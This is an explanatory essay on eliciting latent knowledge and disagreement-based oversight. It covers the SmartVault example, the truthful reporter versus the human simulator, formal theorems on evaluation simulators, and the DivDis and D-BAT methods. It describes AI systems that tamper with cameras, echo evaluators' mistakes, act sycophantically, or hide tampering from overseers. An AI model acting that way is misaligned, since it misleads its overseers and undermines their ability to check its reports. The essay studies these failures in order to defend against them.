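# When rival hypotheses agree on everything humans can check: a limit of disagreement-based oversight

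## The truthful reporter, the human simulator and what people can check

Disagreement-based oversight is a family of methods for supervising AI systems. Developers train several models that fit the same labelled examples, search for new inputs on which the models give different answers, and ask a person which answer is right. It is unresolved whether these methods can distinguish a model that reports the truth from one that reports what a person would believe. The two models may give the same answer on every input that a person can judge. If they do, a person's judgments cannot favour one model over the other. The models then differ only where appearances mislead the person or leave the answer unclear, which is also where people would most want a truthful model.

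The question is part of the broader problem of how to get an AI system to report facts that it represents internally but that don't appear in its visible outputs. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explained this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, using an imaginary building called the SmartVault.

### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is designed to protect a diamond, using sensors and actuators that, in the right combination, can stop even very sophisticated robberies. Its owners can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to work the actuators, so an AI system does it for them. The system relies on a predictor, a model that forecasts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge how good the outcomes in these forecasts look, and the developers train another model to predict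 those judgements. A search procedure then uses that model to pick the actions with the best-looking forecast. This doesn't require anyone to understand the actions, many of which are beyond human understanding.

The search selects plans whose footage looks good, so a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or tampers with the camera can score as highly as one that stops the thief.

Christiano and colleagues look for a remedy inside the predictor. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, something in its computation presumably reflects the tampering, since it could hardly have got the forecast right otherwise. They don't formally define what it means for a model to "know" a fact, but they count it as strong evidence when some feature of the model's computation robustly tracks the fact and improves the model's predictions. They also limit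 themselves to plain questions about the world, such as whether the diamond is in the room after a thief has swapped it for a fake. They set aside cases where the answer is much less clear, such as when someone has spent years replacing the diamond's atoms with new carbon atoms.

To learn such facts, the developers add a reporter, a second output branch that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions like "Is the diamond still there?" In the complicated scenes where an honest answer matters most, the people labelling the training data would often be wrong. The simplest proposal is therefore to train the reporter only on scenes that people understand, such as those in which a weak AI works the actuators and people can follow everything from the footage and the actions. The weak AI may try to tamper with the camera, as long as it does so clumsily enough for people to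 notice. The developers hope that a reporter that answers correctly in these easy scenes will also do so in harder ones.

### Two reporters that fit the same answers

It may not, because at least two quite different reporters fit the training answers perfectly. A truthful reporter (the "direct translator" in the 2021 report) answers with what the predictor represents as true. A human simulator answers with what the overseer would believe after seeing the same observations. The overseer is the person or process that judges a model's answers, together with whatever tools and AI help it has. Christiano and colleagues describe the contrast as one between what a person should believe and what a person would believe.

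"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes both reporters in a simplified setting, where the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by links that record how the probability of one depends on others. The predictor's network might have a variable for every point in space, recording what occupies it. The person's network might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The truthful reporter searches the predictor's points for the diamond and sets the person's variable to match. The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, then infers what a person would infer from them.

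Let *z* be the predictor's internal state for a scene, and let *o*(*z*) be the observations that reach the overseer, here the footage and the record of actions. For a question *q*, the human simulator computes *B*(*q*, *o*(*z*)), where *B* is the overseer's way of forming beliefs. The truthful reporter computes some *T*(*q*, *z*) that can use all of *z*. The human simulator therefore always gives the same answer to *q* for two scenes with identical observations, whatever happened in the vault.

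The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposals from a contest to solve the problem, uses a story to show exactly when the two reporters start to give different answers. A robber puts a screen in front of the camera, playing a film of the room with the diamond in place, and steals the diamond behind it. Over a series of such attempts, the screen goes up faster each time, first in one second, then half a second, then a quarter. On the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames, so the footage holds no trace of it. The reporters would answer "Is the diamond still there?" as follows.

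| Scene | What the footage shows | Truthful reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robbery | The diamond, undisturbed | Yes | Yes |
| Ninth attempt | A screen going up, then the diamond | No | No |
| Tenth attempt | The diamond, undisturbed | No | Yes |

Almost nothing changes in the vault between the ninth attempt and the tenth, and the truthful reporter's answer stays the same. The human simulator's answer flips because the overseer's belief would flip. Both reporters get a perfect score on a training set made up of scenes like the first two, so nobody can tell from the scores which one the training has produced.

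### Rival hypotheses and the inputs that separate them

A hypothesis is any rule from inputs to answers that fits the labelled data. When two hypotheses fit equally well, a natural way to choose between them is to find an input on which they disagree. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give the example of photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that goes by the animal gets every labelled photograph right, and so does one that goes by the background. Their method, DivDis, trains both classifiers together, pushing their answers apart on a second, unlabelled set of photographs, and then uses the label of a photograph on which they differ to choose between them. One label for a cow in the desert is enough. The same problem arises in medical data. In a set of chest X-rays that they cite, many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin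 drain in place to treat it, so a classifier could learn to detect the drain and then do badly on untreated patients.

The photograph of a cow in the desert can show which classifier is right because the two classifiers disagree on it, it appears in the unlabelled collection, and any person can see that the animal is a cow. These conditions can fail separately, so it helps to distinguish four sets of inputs.

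- The labelled cases are the inputs whose answers the models see in training. For the classifiers these are the cows on grass and the camels on sand. For the reporters they are the scenes with the weak AI.
- The checkable cases are all inputs on which the overseer can reliably tell the right answer, including inputs that nobody has yet collected or labelled. Cows in the desert belong here, and so does the robber's ninth attempt. If the labelling is careful, every labelled case is also a checkable one.
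- The pool is the unlabelled collection on which a method compares its hypotheses. In the SmartVault it might consist of plans that a strong AI has proposed, some of them easy to follow and some hopeless.
- Last comes everything the system meets in use, which for the SmartVault means every plan that the AI goes on to carry out and every robbery it faces.

Lee and colleagues give a convenient definition of agreement between hypotheses. They start with all functions whose average error on the labelled distribution is at most some small number ε, and treat two of these functions, *f* and *g*, as equivalent on a dataset *D* if *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every *x* in *D*. They apply this relation to the pool, which reduces an unmanageable space of functions to a finite list of answer patterns. But *D* can be any set of inputs, and applying the relation to the cases people can check separates two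 situations that we cannot distinguish using a labelled dataset alone.

A shortcut ambiguity exists when two hypotheses agree on the labelled cases but differ on some checkable case. For example, labelled photographs may not settle whether the label refers to the animal or the background, but a person can settle it by labelling a photograph on which the two hypotheses differ. An uncheckable ambiguity exists when two hypotheses agree on every checkable case and differ only where the overseer cannot tell the right answer. The truthful reporter and the human simulator are the suspected example.

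The pool does not enter into either definition, though it has a lot to do with what a method can achieve. A shortcut ambiguity may go unnoticed if the pool happens to contain no cows in the desert, even though any child could have resolved it. And an uncheckable ambiguity may show up in the pool quite plainly. The robber's tenth attempt could be sitting there, with one reporter answering "No" and the other "Yes", and the overseer would look at the undisturbed diamond and have no good grounds for choosing. (An overseer who simply trusted the footage would choose the human simulator.)

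In the worst case, the hypotheses agree on everything available before deployment, including the labelled cases, every other case the overseer could have checked, and the whole pool. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that corrupts the vault's computer memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows. If no such plan exists until a strong AI devises one during deployment, comparing the reporters beforehand won't reveal that there are two hypotheses to choose between.

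"Ambiguity" in both of these terms describes a pair of hypotheses, but some current work on model disagreement applies the word to single inputs. For example, *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (2026) counts a datapoint as ambiguous when equally good models disagree on it or on equivalent points nearby. By that measure, the cow in the desert and the tenth attempt, if it were in the pool, would both be ambiguous, although a person can resolve only the cow. In the worst case, no datapoint would be ambiguous.

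Which cases are checkable depends on the overseer's tools. A camera with a higher frame rate would catch the tenth attempt and make the scene checkable. Christiano and colleagues mention several other ways to make more cases checkable: cameras that watch one another, evaluators who pay closer attention, and a person who visits the vault and writes a report. Their main worry about the visitor is that the AI might incapacitate the visitor and write the report itself. A trusted human could also work the actuators, try to fool the people watching, and then label the scene, knowing what really happened. AI assistants might help the overseer understand events that no unaided person could follow. Any of these can turn an uncheckable ambiguity into a shortcut ambiguity, which a single label may then resolve, so it makes sense to call a case uncheckable only relative to a particular overseer at a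 particular time. Christiano and colleagues argue that better overseers shift the problem but don't remove it. The set of checkable cases can grow and still cover a shrinking share of what the system encounters in use, if the AI's plans become complicated faster than the tools improve.

### Two positions

On one view, disagreement methods may extend to hidden truth. Truth and appearance coincide in the labelled data and separate elsewhere, as animal and background do, so a method that can separate animal from background might also separate truth from appearance. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) tried a method of this type on two datasets from *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), in which a good sensor reading may be genuine or faked. They called the outcome a "positive early sign" for scalable oversight,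 which means supervising AI systems on tasks that people struggle to judge. Christiano and colleagues said that if they had to cope with a powerful AI at short notice, they would train a diverse collection of reporters and treat a plan as problematic if any one of them reported tampering. The overseer would not have to decide which reporter is right. They added that the reasoning behind this rule breaks down once training makes the reporters diverse for diversity's sake.

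The other position is that disagreement methods can deal only with shortcuts. They can produce rival hypotheses, but choosing the right one requires an answer from somebody who knows it, and nobody knows the answer for the tenth attempt. The truthful reporter may also never appear among the rivals. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge a basic limitation: disagreement alone does not always suffice to learn the intended rule, since hypotheses can differ over unrelated features while still fitting the labelled data. Someone who holds this position can accept every success with cows and camels and still regard it as weak evidence about the vault.

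## Why the two can agree on every case people can check

The sceptical position depends on the claim that no labels people can produce will favour a truthful reporter over every human simulator. For any one overseer, this follows almost directly from the definitions. When the overseer can check a case, their belief about it is true, so the human simulator gives the same answer as the truthful reporter, provided the predictor represents the scene correctly.

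Developers might escape this by taking labels from someone who knows more than the overseer. A reporter that simulates *B*, the overseer's way of forming beliefs, would then make mistakes on the training data that a truthful reporter avoids. Christiano and colleagues tried a series of increasingly well-informed labellers, and for each one looked for a reporter that would fit the labels without being truthful.

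Christiano and colleagues conduct the argument as a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker tries to describe a possible world in which that training produces a bad one. The world must be coherent, but the breaker doesn't have to show that it is likely. The failure must also be clear-cut, which means that the question is plain, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the predictor correctly forecasts the consequences of an event that the reporter denies. One such world is enough to reject the proposal. They chose this strict standard because they feared that a method suited to human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, before anyone had time to develop another. They exclude silly counterexamples, such as a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", because the usual techniques for favouring simpler models would probably prevent them.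 This kind of argument can show that a dataset doesn't guarantee a good reporter, but not how often training on it would produce a bad one.

### Labels from easy scenes

Both reporters fit the dataset of easy scenes perfectly. The counterexample requires only that the predictor represent some facts that a person watching the footage would miss.

If every training label is correct, the truthful reporter and the human simulator score equally well, but labelling errors favour the simulator. Suppose a labeller fails to notice a fake diamond in one training scene. The human simulator reproduces the mistake because it models the person who made it, while the truthful reporter answers correctly and is marked down. Simulating a person who looks at the footage is in a sense the correct way to predict these labels, since people produced them by looking at the footage.

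Christiano and colleagues nevertheless regard errors as the lesser problem. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is clearly better. They could train an AI critic to point out how a labeller might be wrong, and drop the scenes where the labeller then becomes unsure. They could also find the few examples that most influence how the reporter behaves in confusing situations, and relabel or discard them. The tolerable error rate depends on how much data the reporter needs. If it needed a billion labels without a mistake, the error rate would have to be about one in a billion, which the 2021 report describes as potentially achievable with enough care. If 10,000 examples were enough, any rate well below one in 10,000 would do.

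It also makes sense to consider errors in the data second, because a training method that favoured the truthful reporter on perfect data would still favour it if the data had a few mistakes. But perfect data alone leaves the two reporters tied, and nobody can say how many mistakes the method could tolerate until they find something that breaks the tie.

### Labels from the person who planned the tampering

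The next labeller is the trusted human who operates the vault and tries to fool the people watching. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this operator's advantage with a camera that has a hundred software vulnerabilities. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An observer of similar intelligence happens to think of numbers 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign that anyone has exploited them, and concludes the camera is working properly.

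The operator labels this scene "tampered". A reporter that simulates the observer gets it wrong, and the truthful reporter gets it right as long as the trick didn't also fool the predictor. This dataset separates the truthful reporter from the original human simulator because the operator's knowledge makes the scene checkable.

However, the observer would have understood the plan if the operator had explained it. The plan uses only human concepts, and the observer simply didn't think of vulnerability 9. A different human simulator could therefore check for all hundred vulnerabilities, as a tireless observer would. In the simplified setting where a person reasons with a Bayesian network, this reporter uses the person's own network to draw the best conclusions it can from the footage and actions. Its conclusions can't be perfect because an operator could, for instance, encrypt a message, and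 recovering the text would take an impractical amount of computation.

The other reporter doesn't need perfect predictions to match the truthful reporter on this dataset. If the predictor correctly forecast that the footage would look normal after the hack, it must have detected the vulnerability the operator used. Christiano and colleagues infer that a reporter attached to the same system, and doing its best with human concepts, would find the vulnerability too. If the predictor missed the hack, both reporters answer wrongly. In neither case does a scene in the training set give the truthful reporter an advantage.

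This step assumes that the simulator has enough compute to find every explanation that matters for the training labels, which may not be true. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center's contest announcement, one condition for a hard case is that human questioners can't come up with questions that require difficult inference. The announcement leaves open that the training's designers might find a trick for generating such questions. Simulating a thorough observer could then take more computation than reading off the truth.

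In use, the reporters give different answers about the transistor attack on the vault's memory. The human model of the world lacks the relevant physics, so even the most careful reasoning within that model finds nothing wrong. Simulating an operator instead of an observer doesn't help either, because a human who carried out that plan would most likely have found it by chance and would be as surprised by the result as an observer.

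### Labels from people with AI help

The obvious response is to improve people's understanding. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean everything people do to learn more about the world, from reading books to running experiments, and suppose that AI assistants could do much of this work quickly.

Such assistants might themselves be untrustworthy, and several proposals try to address this. In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it among AI assistants, and the developers train a stronger assistant on the results. Both rely on breaking a task down until a person can judge the smallest pieces. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that all this works, and that the assistants honestly report whatever they can discover with the time and computing power available.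 An operator with this help could learn the physics of the transistor attack, carry it out and label it correctly. A reporter limited to unaided human concepts would then fail in training.

The reporter that survives simulates the best-assisted human. It is a problem only if the predictor has some knowledge that the assistants couldn't pass on. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for training a neural network, adjusts the network's parameters little by little to reduce its errors. The counterexample assumes that this procedure can acquire some useful knowledge with much less computation than it takes to discover and explain the same knowledge in human terms. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a future version of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training it might take far less computation than training a model that can also explain why a particular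 protein folds the way it does.

According to the Alignment Research Center, people could eventually understand the missing facts with enough time or AI assistance, but not with the computing power available for the task. That power is limited because the researchers want a method that adds only a little to the cost of training the system without safeguards, so that developers have no economic reason to skip it. Someone willing to spend many times more on understanding could reject this counterexample.

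This step also has the least direct support. Christiano and colleagues say only that the gap is plausible. They accept that someone might find a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, which would defeat the counterexample, but they didn't know how that argument would go.

If the gap exists, better-informed labels penalise a reporter that simulates an unaided person, but not one that simulates a person with the same assistants, debates and evidence as the labeller.

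### Labels from a better model of the world

The last attempt is to use gradient descent to improve people's knowledge as well as the predictor's. In a speculative scheme called imitative generalisation, developers consider possible changes to a person's model of the world and train a system to predict what forecasts the person, with AI help, would make after adopting each change. They then search for the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes the person finds improbable. If the search takes no more compute than training the predictor did, people might acquire knowledge as good as the predictor's and use it to operate the vault and label the results.

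Ideally, the new model would add to the old one, perhaps describing transistors in detail while leaving "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. In the worst case, the model that forecasts best lacks those concepts. This is an ontology mismatch, in which the basic things and relations in one model's description of the world don't correspond in any obvious way to those in another's. People could use the new model to forecast the footage without knowing how to answer "Is the diamond in the room?" The new model might also use the familiar names for different things, which could be worse because people might not notice.

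In the earlier attempts, people could still produce labels, and some human simulator matched those labels. In this case, people may be unable to label anything except the observations.

A mismatch between human and AI concepts could take several forms. A person might think in terms of solid objects and an AI in terms of atoms. Christiano and colleagues find this picture helpful but don't think a deep mismatch about physics is very likely. An AI might also forecast events using principles about societies that make no reference to what any individual believes or wants. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy cases, in which much of a model's reasoning has no short description in human terms. Their example in 2021 was large language models, whose internal workings were partly recognisable and partly not. They also found more optimistic accounts plausible, in which AI systems think largely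 in familiar concepts.

People might be able to interpret even an alien model once they have it to study. Suppose aliens who were simulating our universe gave us their code and enough computing power to run it. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the rules unaided. With the program running in front of us, we might need only a few years to find the mapping between its variables and ordinary objects, and that mapping might then seem obviously right. Christiano and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but they want a procedure that identifies the right mapping for any model. If developers simply search for a mapping whose answers look right to people, they may end up with a human simulator again.

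The contest announcement adds two conditions that matter for methods based on comparing cases. First, after the tampering, there may be no further action that would reveal it, because the camera and actuators could be connected to a convincing simulation instead of the vault. Second, plans that lead to undetectable tampering may have nothing recognisably in common with plans whose tampering people can detect. The robber with the screen was a much easier case, since the tenth attempt closely resembled the ninth and a suspicious overseer could have compared the two. The Alignment Research Center suspected that better data alone wouldn't solve the problem, and that training would probably have to consider both the reporter's answers and how it computes them.

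### A formal version of the argument

The counterexamples are informal, and it may be unclear how much the argument depends on the diamond. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem more exactly, using causal influence diagrams. A causal influence diagram represents an environment as variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. Some variables are determined by chance, some are an agent's decisions, and some are utilities, the scores that training is designed to maximise. An arrow into a decision shows what information the agent has when it decides.

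A variable is latent for a party if that party doesn't directly observe it. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who worked out its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and stopped being latent for Johann Galle when he saw it through a telescope in 1846. Two parties can also infer different things from the same data. If a drone streamed its laser measurements to a human who couldn't interpret them, the drone would have much better guesses than the human about the objects around it. Latent is a broader category than uncheckable, because a person may be able to infer a latent fact quite reliably. But developers can't compute a training score directly from a variable that is latent for them.

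Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one that the agent's own model makes most probable. This is the answer a truthful reporter gives, although they reserve "truthful" for answers that are actually true. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy is honest but not truthful when passing on one of their mistakes. They prove that honest and true answers coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle the question. Rewarding true answers therefore gives such an agent an incentive to be honest during training, but the difficulty arises after training.

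Their example is an agent that judges whether computer code is correct, trained on snippets that a human engineer has labelled. Let *Y* be whether the code is really correct, *E* the engineer's verdict and *D* the agent's answer. The agent's goal could be to make *D* match *Y*, as far as it can tell, or to make *D* match *E*. An agent with the second goal is an evaluation simulator, which generalises the human simulator to any process that checks answers. The table shows what each goal requires if the engineer labels the training snippets perfectly.

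| Snippet | In the training data? | *Y*: is it correct? | *E*: engineer's verdict | Truthful reporter | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working code | Yes | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Code with a plain error | Yes | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Code with a subtle, deliberate fault | No | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

Friedl and colleagues call this situation goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two utility functions, *U* and *Ũ*, if the same policies (rules for choosing answers) are optimal for both under every distribution (way the environment generates cases) used in training. In the example, the ambiguity lasts as long as the engineer judges all the training snippets correctly.

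Theorem 5.2 covers this case of perfect feedback. Suppose the evaluator scores answers by its own best guess, and it makes no mistakes on the training distributions but does make mistakes on some other distribution. Suppose also that the training strategy is indifferent between all agents that act optimally on the training distributions. Then the training strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

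The proof uses an agent that does whatever is optimal for matching the evaluator, in training and everywhere else. Under the training distributions, the same policies are optimal for matching the evaluator and for matching the truth, so this agent also gets a perfect score for truth. Under the distribution where the evaluator errs, the agent repeats the error. The strategy may produce any agent that is optimal in training, so it may produce this one.

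Theorem 5.1 concerns imperfect feedback and has a stronger conclusion. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that is fully optimal in training is dishonest and simulates the evaluator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth.

In the code example, the engineer's mistakes reward a dishonest answer only if the agent can learn to predict them. Suppose some training snippets fail only on very large numbers, and the engineer marks seven out of ten of them correct. When the agent recognises such a snippet, its best guess about the code is "incorrect", but its best guess about the engineer's verdict is "correct", so it scores more on average by answering "correct". If the engineer marked only three out of ten correct, and the agent couldn't tell which,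 "incorrect" would be the best guess about both the code and the verdict, and the honest answer would still score more.

Theorem 5.1 makes precise the earlier point that errors favour the human simulator, but it applies only to agents that achieve the best possible score. Real training usually stops short of that and may settle on a simpler rule that fits the labels slightly less well, in which case the margin for error would matter. The theorem also excludes any case where the agent's answer indirectly affects its score, such as when an engineer changes their verdict after reading the AI's explanation.

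*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a hypothesis about a model's alignment as verifiable from behaviour only if no other hypothesis would lead to the same distribution of observable data. If the evaluation covers only checkable cases, the hypothesis that a reporter is truthful fails this test, because a human simulator would produce the same data. A reporter could therefore be entirely truthful without an evaluator being able to verify it.

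### What the premises leave open

Friedl and colleagues summarise their result as showing that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. Theorem 5.2 proves a narrower claim, and its premises show how training might avoid this limit.

The word "may" does not imply any particular probability. Someone could accept the theorem and think that training would almost always produce a truthful reporter, or almost never. The theorem rules out only a guarantee of truthfulness based on good training scores.

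The theorem relies mainly on the assumption that the training strategy is indifferent. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. If this holds for every agent that is optimal in training, then training may produce any one of them, and the proof shows that an evaluation simulator is among them. But a strategy that uses only behavioural feedback can still favour one kind of agent, because the network's design and the training algorithm make some rules easier to learn than others. If developers knew that their method favoured honesty, the assumption would be false and the theorem wouldn't apply. They can't take assurance from a bias they don't know about, even if it happens to favour honesty.

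The theorem also assumes that the agent and the developers share the same set of variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. This rules out the ontology mismatch that made the last dataset fail, so the risk exists even when the agent has a variable for "the diamond is in the room". Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that with a mismatch, it is hard to say what an honest answer would be when a question corresponds to nothing in the agent's model. Shared variables also give some reason for optimism, because a truthful reporter only has to read off the predictor's variable for the diamond, and training that favours simple rules might well find that reporter first.

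Finally, the evaluator must be wrong about at least one case outside training. That is easy to accept for any real evaluator, but the errors don't have to be common or important for the theorem to hold. An engineer who misjudged one contrived program in a billion would satisfy the premise.

### Whether training favours honesty

The main reply to this argument is that real training isn't equally likely to produce either of the two. Christiano and colleagues themselves thought it plausible that the simplest dataset would be enough. The predictor already has to understand a scene to forecast it, and the most natural way to answer questions may be to put that understanding into words. They reported that many people optimistic about alignment seemed to be counting on something like this.

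*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) collects some evidence that a model might learn honest behaviour and ignore some of the errors in its feedback. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to fit simpler functions earlier in training, which would favour honest behaviour if it is the simplest rule that roughly fits the feedback. The paper cites Burns and colleagues (2023), who trained strong models on the labels of weaker ones and found that the strong models corrected some of the weaker models' mistakes. They did so more reliably after extra training, without labels, on material related to the task. A likely explanation is that this training made the relevant concept easier to learn than the mistaken versions of it in the weaker models' labels.

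The strong models also copied some of the mistakes. Harris and colleagues argue that this happens with systematic errors, where a simple but unwanted rule accounts for a lot of the feedback. Their main example is sycophancy, in which a language model tends to follow the very simple rule "agree with the user". A preference for simplicity helps only if the honest rule is the simpler one, and Christiano and colleagues give two reasons why it may not be. The more the predictor's concepts differ from ours, the more complicated the translation between them becomes. And a predictor that forecasts scenes with people in them already needs a good model of how people think, which a human simulator could reuse with little added complexity.

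Harris and colleagues also tested a method that tries to influence what a model learns from flawed feedback. They showed a small language model one-digit addition problems with a user's proposed answer and trained it to say whether the answer was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point. Accepting one earned *s* points, where *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 depending on how easily swayed the simulated evaluator was. In one version, the prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. At test time, the researchers described an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all, stricter than any in training. The false-positive rate (how often the model accepted wrong answers) averaged 21.6% over nine runs, compared with 47.9% for models trained without the descriptions. In six of the nine runs the model learned to use the description, but in the other three it stayed sycophantic.

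This is modest evidence that a model can extrapolate from flawed evaluators to a better one. But the model had been rewarded more for honesty than for agreement whenever *s* was below 1. The developers also knew every right answer and used them to calculate the scores, which they couldn't do for the robber's tenth attempt. The models trained without descriptions are arguably more instructive. If the values of *s* were spread evenly over their range, accepting a wrong answer earned 1 point on average, the same as rejecting it. Because the reward favoured neither response, the models kept the original model's sycophantic habits, and training left the false-positive rate at 47.4%, about where it had been before.

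In the December 2021 report, Christiano estimated a probability of perhaps 50% that a general solution exists and 25% that major progress would come within a year, while noting that the three authors had different views. A general solution would be a training strategy that makes an AI report what it knows however training has shaped its internal workings. That is a demanding target, and a method could fall short of it and still work on the systems people actually build. The 2026 theorems don't exclude a general solution, since a strategy that uses a model's internal workings could still favor one agent over another that behaves the same way. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which examine those workings, to provide feedback in training.

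## How disagreement methods find rival hypotheses, and their results on shortcut problems

Disagreement methods find several hypotheses that fit the labels by also training the models to give different answers on the pool. Training the same network several times from different random starting points usually isn't enough, because every run may learn the same simple rule, such as relying on the background.

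The methods differ mainly in how much disagreement they require. For example, a pool for the cows and camels problem might contain ten photographs: four cows on grass, four camels on sand, one cow on sand and one camel on grass. An animal classifier and a background classifier give different answers only on the last two. Daniels and colleagues call the share of the pool on which the competing concepts give different answers the mix rate, which is 0.2 here. A method succeeds if it finds one hypothesis that classifies all ten photographs by animal and another that classifies them all by background.

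### DivDis: heads whose answers are independent

DivDis uses a single network with several heads, which are output layers that share all the earlier layers and each stand for one hypothesis. Each training step uses a batch of labelled inputs and a batch from the pool, at roughly twice the cost of an ordinary step. Lee and colleagues train the network to minimise

Σᵢ *L*(*f*ᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*(*f*ᵢ, *f*ⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ *R*(*f*ᵢ).

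Here *f*ᵢ is the *i*-th head, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the developers choose. *L* is the head's average error on the labelled cases, which is low when the head gives a high probability to the right label. *I* is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the pool. *R* is an optional penalty on a head whose overall proportions of answers differ from what the developers expect, which discourages a head from answering "cow" to the entire pool.

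Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. For two heads that each choose between two answers, it is

*I* = Σ *P*(*a*, *b*) ln [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*₁(*a*) *P*₂(*b*))],

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the share of the pool on which head 1 answers *a* and head 2 answers *b*, *P*₁(*a*) and *P*₂(*b*) are the shares on which each head gives those answers overall, and the sum runs over the four combinations. It is zero when the heads' answers are statistically independent.

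Lee and colleagues penalize mutual information between the heads' answers rather than simply rewarding disagreement. If they only rewarded disagreement, one head could compute the same answer as another and reverse it, so the two would disagree on every input while relying on the same feature. The penalty discourages this because a reversed answer completely determines the original.

On the ten photographs, however, the penalty also penalizes the right pair. Both heads answer "cow" on four photographs and "camel" on four, and they split once in each direction, so *I* = 0.8 ln(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 ln(0.1/0.25), or about 0.19. If the background head made two mistakes, answering "camel" for one cow on grass and "cow" for one camel on sand, the heads would disagree on four photographs and the mutual information would fall to about 0.02. The labelled data contain similar photographs, and training on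 them favours the correct answers, so the outcome depends partly on λ₁. The conflict disappears if the pool has two cows on grass, three camels on sand, three cows on sand and two camels on grass. The mix rate is then 0.5, the two concepts are independent, and the right pair has zero mutual information.

After training, Lee and colleagues choose a head by ranking the inputs in the pool by the total distance between the heads' predictions, Σ|*f*ᵢ(*x*) − *f*ⱼ(*x*)|. They obtain labels for the top *m* inputs, usually 16, and keep the head that gets the most of them right. Labelling a random sample also works but wastes labels on inputs where the heads agree. For random labels, they prove that *m* = 2(ln 2*N* − ln δ)/Δ² is enough to pick the best of *N* heads with probability at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. For example, if two heads'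 error rates differ by 0.3, 98 random labels are enough to pick the better one with probability at least 95%. In practice, fewer labels than the bound requires can be enough. In one of their experiments, about 32 random labels were enough, as was a single label when they chose the input by disagreement.

A person can sometimes choose the right head without any new label. In the same experiment, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer, and found that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Anyone who knew that only the vehicle mattered could have picked the right head from one labelled image.

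### D-BAT: a new model that contradicts the old one

At about the same time, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) developed a similar method called D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training) in *Agree to Disagree*. Developers can't measure a model's error on the pool without labels. But if some rule is right on both the labelled data and the pool, it must be one of the rules that fit the labelled data, so the model's error on the pool can't exceed its disagreement there with whichever of those rules differs from it most. D-BAT tries to find that rule.

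It trains separate models in sequence. The developers train a model *h*₁ in the ordinary way and then hold it fixed while they train *h*₂ to minimise

*L*(*h*₂) + α *A*(*h*₁, *h*₂).

*L* is again the error on the labelled cases, α is a weight, and *A* is the average over the pool of

−ln [*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to "cow". The expression in square brackets is the chance that the models would give different answers if each picked its answer at random with those probabilities. The penalty is zero when they are certain to differ, and grows without limit as they become certain to agree. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both models at once, but found it unstable and likely to lose the simplest rule, which might be the right one.

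D-BAT provably works in a simplified setting where every object has a colour and a shape, and either one perfectly predicts the label in the labelled data. The existing model predicts the label from colour. If colour and shape conflict for every object in the pool, the model that minimises the D-BAT loss predicts the label from shape.

Colour and shape always conflict in that proof, but animal and background conflict on only two of the ten photographs. Suppose the right pair gives each of its answers with probability 0.9. The penalty is about 0.20 for each of those two photographs and 1.71 for each of the other eight, so D-BAT can reduce its loss by making *h*₂ call an ordinary cow on grass a camel. A small α weakens this incentive. Pagliardini and colleagues used values from 1 down to one millionth. They chose smaller values for pools close to the labelled data and for larger networks, because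 larger networks can more easily disagree without learning a useful new feature.

### A dispute about the right amount of disagreement

Pagliardini and colleagues argued that mutual information was the wrong measure of diversity. Their example uses points on a square, with one class in the top left quarter and the other in the bottom right, so that a vertical and a horizontal line both separate the labelled points perfectly. In the other two quarters the lines always give opposite answers, so their mutual information there is as high as it can be. Minimising it leads to a diagonal line that corresponds to neither feature. But the pool in Lee and colleagues' original version covered all four quarters, so the lines agree on half of its points and their answers are independent.

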